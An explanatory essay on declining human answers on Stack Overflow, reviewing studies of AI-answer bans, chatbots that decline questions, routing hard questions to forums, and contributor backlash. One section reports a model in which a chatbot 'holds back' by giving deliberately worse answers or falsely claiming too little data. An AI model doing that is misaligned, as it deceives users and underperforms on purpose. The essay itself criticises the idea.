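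According to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, agents use the "Today I Learned" posts and Blueprints more than questions and answers. It isn't clear how many agents take part. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that people began creating agents on the service at up to ten times the earlier rate, but gives no starting number. The existing community was unenthusiastic, and the announcement stood at minus 48 votes on the company's discussion site, according to the blog post *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*.

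People contribute judgment when they choose the tasks, connect agents to their own Stack Overflow accounts, or add reports themselves. The service also instructs agents to show their owners each draft before publishing. The value of that review depends on whether the owner reads the draft before approving it, and an owner who let an agent solve the problem may not know enough to object to what the draft says.

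The reports from other users are the most promising part. Suppose an agent recommends `utcnow()` because it makes the two Berlin logs agree. Another agent might convert the reading to a timestamp on a different machine, find the fault and report it. But many reports from the same model are less reassuring than the same number of independent reports, because the agents may all miss the same faults. If ten reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one does is 89%. If ten agents run the same model and all notice or miss the same faults, the chance stays at 20%. If those agents run the code in different conditions, it will be somewhere in between.

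Stack Overflow says the service captures real model failures and their fixes, which are hard to generate synthetically. That seems right, and the service could supply some of the recent technical explanations that the human site now lacks. It will supply fewer opinions from people who have worked with a design for a year, unless those people come back to write them.

### Which human contributions can AI supply?

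Explanations are the easiest to replace. Models can write them in any quantity, and tests or agents' reports can catch many factual errors. People are still needed to check whether an explanation helps its intended reader, and to describe experience that nobody has recorded.

Models can also produce arguments for both sides of a dispute, and disagreement between AI judges can indicate that a question is difficult. But neither the arguments nor the disagreement shows which people hold each view, how strongly they hold it, or what would change their minds.

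Automatic checks and AI judges can replace some human judgment. Automatic checks can judge results more reliably than voters, and AI judges can apply a clear rubric about as consistently as people. But people still have to write the rubric and decide how much weight each criterion gets. AI developers may need far fewer human judgments, but the remaining ones are harder to make. For a new software library, they would have to come from programmers who have used it long enough to know what the rubric left out.

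## What could keep people answering in public?

A programmer who has used a new library for a year gains very little by explaining its faults to strangers. Stack Overflow offers reputation points and an audience, but both are worth less now that the site gets about a thousand questions a month. People have proposed banning AI-written answers, having chatbots pass some questions to forums, and giving contributors more say over how companies use their work. Stack Overflow has also redesigned its site. Researchers have measured the effects of the bans, but most of the other evidence comes from simulations or different kinds of site.

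### Bans on AI-written answers

By April 2023, 18 sites in the Stack Exchange network had banned AI-written answers. A ban could increase or reduce the supply of public answers. People can ask a chatbot directly, so a site that promises human answers may attract more questions. But a ban also takes away a tool that helps contributors write. According to the University of Florida's *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities*, people who used AI posted almost 17% more answers a day than people who didn't, and their answers were about 23% shorter.

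Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, found some support for both effects. They matched 15 of the sites with bans to 85 without, using features such as age, number of questions and share of questions answered. They then used difference-in-differences to compare weekly activity from ChatGPT's release to 8 April 2023.

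| Sites | New questions | Questions with an accepted answer within eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | up 13% | down 3.3 points, from about 17% |
| Science and technology | no clear change | no clear change |
| Other subjects | up about 25% | down 6.7 points, from about 20% |

The number of answers per question stayed about the same.

A typical site outside science and technology got about nine questions a week, so a rise of 25% means only about two more. No site in the sample got more than about 525 questions in a week, so the sample cannot have included Stack Overflow, which was getting roughly 25,000 a week just before the study began. The science and technology sites that most resemble Stack Overflow showed no clear effect. When the researchers used a method better suited to bans that start on different dates, the estimated rise in questions across all sites fell to about 7% and was no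 longer statistically significant, but the results for sites outside science and technology held up.

The extra questions alone could account for more than half of the fall in the share of questions that got quick accepted answers. Suppose 20 of every 100 questions used to get one. If 25 more questions arrive and still only 20 get one, the share drops from 20% to 16%. The share fell to an estimated 13% or so, so something else slowed the answers too. Ma and colleagues found that questions on these sites became longer and more subjective after the bans, which would make them slower to answer. The loss of AI-written answers probably explains little of the drop, since a detector flagged only 3.6% of all answers as AI-written, though it may have missed many.

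A delay in answering matters less to a developer collecting human explanations than to the person waiting for one. An answer that takes a day is as useful for training as one that takes an hour, as long as the asker comes back.

The rise in questions occurred mainly on sites about subjects where ChatGPT gave poor answers in early 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, so fewer subjects would see such a rise today. Ma and colleagues also credit people's desire for human contact, but the evidence for that is weak. The estimated rise was about 12% on the more sociable sites and 15% on the less sociable ones. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but a direct test found no clear difference between the two.

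Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same wave of bans. They found that questions and answers fell in number and quality, and fewer questions were resolved. In their account, some of the human answers that replaced the banned ones were worse on average, and the fewer, weaker answers then discouraged people from asking, especially people with good questions.

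The two studies may disagree because they cover different sites. Ma and colleagues describe the earlier sample as dominated by Stack Overflow, where AI was already helping people answer questions. On a small site about a language or a hobby, a promise of human answers may matter more than losing that help.

The evidence from Stack Overflow fits Wang and Zheng's account of volume but not of quality. *Unraveling the Impact* found fewer questions and answers on the site after its ban. It also compared the site's posts with those in AskProgramming, a Reddit community. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more complex than AskProgramming's and got more upvotes. In an accompanying experiment with 440 people, contributors tried harder to show what they knew when a site restricted AI. The additional upvotes could also mean that moderators were removing weak answers.

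Banning AI-written answers on a programming site probably leaves fewer answers, but makes it more certain that people wrote them. That could suit a developer who wants human judgments, if moderators can enforce the ban. It may also suit the people who write the most. In a survey of 217 users of online knowledge communities, Pang and colleagues saw signs that more active participants preferred stricter rules and labels, while less active ones were more willing to let content compete on quality.

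Ma and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a site marks some questions as open to AI and others as reserved for people. This would give developers a labeled set of human answers, which they cannot get from a general ban with patchy enforcement. The researchers didn't test the proposal.

### A chatbot that declines to answer

A chatbot could also send people back to the forums by leaving some questions unanswered. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025) asked when this would benefit the company that runs the chatbot in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*. Their earlier model of a chatbot competing with a forum left out how missing forum posts affect retraining, but the 2025 model includes this effect.

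The model starts with a new topic about which the chatbot knows nothing. In each round, the share of users who post on the forum adds to the chatbot's data. In the paper's example, the chatbot's accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−0.3 × data)

The forum is always worth 0.5 to a user. If the chatbot is answering, the share of users who choose it is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(10 × (0.5 − accuracy)))

The company can answer from the start, or stay silent for four rounds while everybody uses the forum. These formulas give the following results:

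| Round | Accuracy, always answering | Accuracy, silent at first | Users served, always answering | Users served, silent at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 35% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 59% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 71% | 88% |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 82% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 88% | 92% |

Over ten rounds, the silent start raises the company's revenue by about 5% and the total benefit to users by about 8%. Users are worse off only in round four, when the chatbot would already have been slightly better than the forum.

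The gain in revenue depends on assuming that revenue grows with the square of the chatbot's share of users, so that doubling the share quadruples revenue. If revenue were proportional to the share, the same four rounds of silence would lower the company's revenue by about 15%.

Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that if a chatbot holds back in any round, it will have more data in every later round, provided that accuracy doesn't rise too steeply with data, given how readily users switch. Otherwise a slightly better chatbot could draw so many people off the forum that it would lose its lead in data. More data doesn't guarantee more revenue or happier users, however. Users are sure not to lose if the chatbot's answers are clearly worse than the forum's when it holds back and the company then waits until they are nearly as good. In the example, the threshold is an accuracy of about 0.37.

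Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge that people who get no answer from one chatbot will ask another, and they compare the problem to the tragedy of the commons. If one of five equal companies declines to answer some questions, it loses customers to the other four, but all five can train on the public threads that result. A regulator could require every company to decline such questions, but it would have to know which topics each model was still bad at.

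The forum in the model is also healthier than Stack Overflow. Its value stays at 0.5 no matter how few people use it, and everyone left without an answer posts there. On Stack Overflow in late 2026, many of those people would find hardly anyone to answer them. Real AI models can also learn about new software from manuals and by running code, so a company has less to gain from waiting for forum posts.

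The paper's definition of "holding back" includes giving worse answers than the chatbot could and claiming to have too little data. Either would mislead users in order to improve later answers, which seems a bad habit to build into an assistant. A chatbot could avoid this problem by giving its best answer, admitting its doubts and offering to help write a forum post, though this would probably send fewer people to the forum than holding back would.

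### Passing a model's hard questions to a forum

*From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) proposes that the AI company itself pass questions on to a forum. Each week, the company would offer some questions that its model handles badly, and the forum would decide which ones to publish. The company would get human answers in exchange for giving the forum interesting questions. It would not pay the forum, because Fono and colleagues worry that volunteers would resent working for free on questions the forum was paid to post, and that the forum would come to depend on its sponsor.

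They simulated a year of this, from July 2024 to July 2025, using real questions from five Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow and Mathematics. The company could offer 100 questions a week and the forum could publish up to 50. They measured a question's value to the company by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, and its value to the forum by the number of views it had received.

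These two values were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.064. Fono and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, but it is a mild one. A strong negative correlation would mean that readers avoided the questions most useful to the model. With no correlation, about 1% of questions will be in the top tenth on both measures. These questions are hard to find when neither side wants to reveal its own scores.

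The company does better if it learns what the forum tends to accept. The table gives the results for Pythia 6.9B, a small open model, as a share of the best each side achieved when both shared all their information.

| How the company chose questions | Company's result | Forum's result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16% | 37% |
| The most surprising ones | 50% | 31% |
| Surprising ones that the forum would probably accept | 63% | 70% |

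Offering only the most surprising questions was worse for the forum than offering random ones. Taking the forum's past decisions into account helped both sides. The pattern was the same with two versions of Meta's Llama model.

The simulation tests how to choose questions, but not whether anyone would answer them. People had posted all the questions on the sites in the ordinary way, and volunteers might feel differently about a question from an AI company. View counts don't measure willingness to answer. Perplexity is also a rough guide to what a model needs to learn, because odd wording can give an easy question high perplexity.

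Fifty questions a week is about 217 a month, which would be more than a fifth of what Stack Overflow received in September 2026. The added questions would all be hard, and a shrinking group of people would have to answer them. The person with the problem might also not be in the thread to test the answers. In the Berlin case, somebody had to try the first answer and report that the logs now matched. A company that took a question from a private chat would need to get its author to join the thread, or at least get permission to publish the question.

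### What contributors want in return

All these plans need volunteers who are willing to help AI companies, and many of Stack Overflow's are not. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) tracks reactions to the company's AI plans from April 2023 to July 2025. The announcement of its OpenAI partnership ended at minus 1,065 votes, and the one about Google at minus 459. The original ban on AI-written answers had reached plus 5,249, the highest score ever on the network's main policy site. When the company overruled that policy in 2023, 125 moderators signed the strike letter, and fewer questions were closed during the strike.

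Many of the complaints were about credit. Stack Overflow's posts carry a Creative Commons license that requires anyone who reuses them to name the author and to share adapted versions on the same terms. Contributors objected that these conditions have little effect in practice once a model has trained on the posts, because its answers may not credit anyone. Others objected to the lack of consent or payment. One wrote, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free," in a comment that had a net score of 107.

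Scholtz and colleagues looked closely at 81 responses by established users. People who reply to an announcement like this are likely to be angrier than those who ignore it, so the responses don't show how many contributors felt the same way. The researchers don't claim that the anger caused the fall in posting.

The best measurement of how people react when a site offers their work for AI training comes from photography. In August 2020 Unsplash, a site for free stock photos, released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to train AI. Contributors were not paid and could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,298 photographers whose work was in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures had qualified but were left out. Relative to the second group, the first group's uploads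 fell by about 1.1 a month, or 38% of their earlier rate.

Few of them left altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5% of the accounts in the first group had disappeared, compared with 3.8% in the second. Photographers who had professional equipment or advertised themselves for hire cut back more. The researchers could also follow a smaller number of the photographers on Instagram and found no similar drop there, which suggests that they were turning away from Unsplash rather than from photography.

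The 38% estimate may be too high. Before the release, the first group uploaded about three pictures a month and the second about one. If everybody had cut their uploads by a third for some unrelated reason, the first group would have lost about 0.6 more pictures a month than the second, which is more than half of the estimated effect. The groups had moved in parallel for the previous 18 months, but that doesn't rule out such a change later. The share of photographers in the first group who uploaded anything in a given month also fell by roughly a quarter relative to the second group, so some effect seems likely.

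The 38% figure probably would not apply to Stack Overflow, because photographers for hire can lose work to image generators, whereas programmers never sold their answers. Even a 38% loss would be small next to the 99% fall in questions. But contributors' anger could matter more now, because so much depends on the few who remain.

Scholtz and colleagues recommend involving contributors in decisions, crediting them, and letting them refuse to have their posts used for training. Refusals can leave gaps in a shared thread. If the person who warned about timestamps in the Berlin thread opted out, a developer could train on the faulty answer without the correction. Asking for consent before people post would work better, but it wouldn't cover posts already in the archive.

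### Stack Overflow's redesign

Stack Overflow has tried to give people more reasons to visit. Stack Overflow (2026) lists the previous year's changes, including an AI assistant, coding challenges, better chat, and support for questions with no single right answer. The company also let more people vote and comment. It opened a test version of a redesigned site on 24 February 2026 and planned the full launch for April.

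Letting people comment without first earning reputation is the change most likely to produce useful data, because newcomers could then point out faults they notice, though this only helps if newcomers still visit.

No study seems to have measured the effect of the redesign on posting, and the monthly totals are not encouraging. By Cornelißen's figures, the number of new questions fell by 77% in the year to December 2025 and by another 77% in the nine months to September 2026. The redesign may have slowed the decline, but it's impossible to tell from the totals.

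The company's plan for March was to send some users to the new version automatically while others stayed on the old one. If it chose those users at random, comparing how often the two groups asked, answered and commented would show whether the new design helped.
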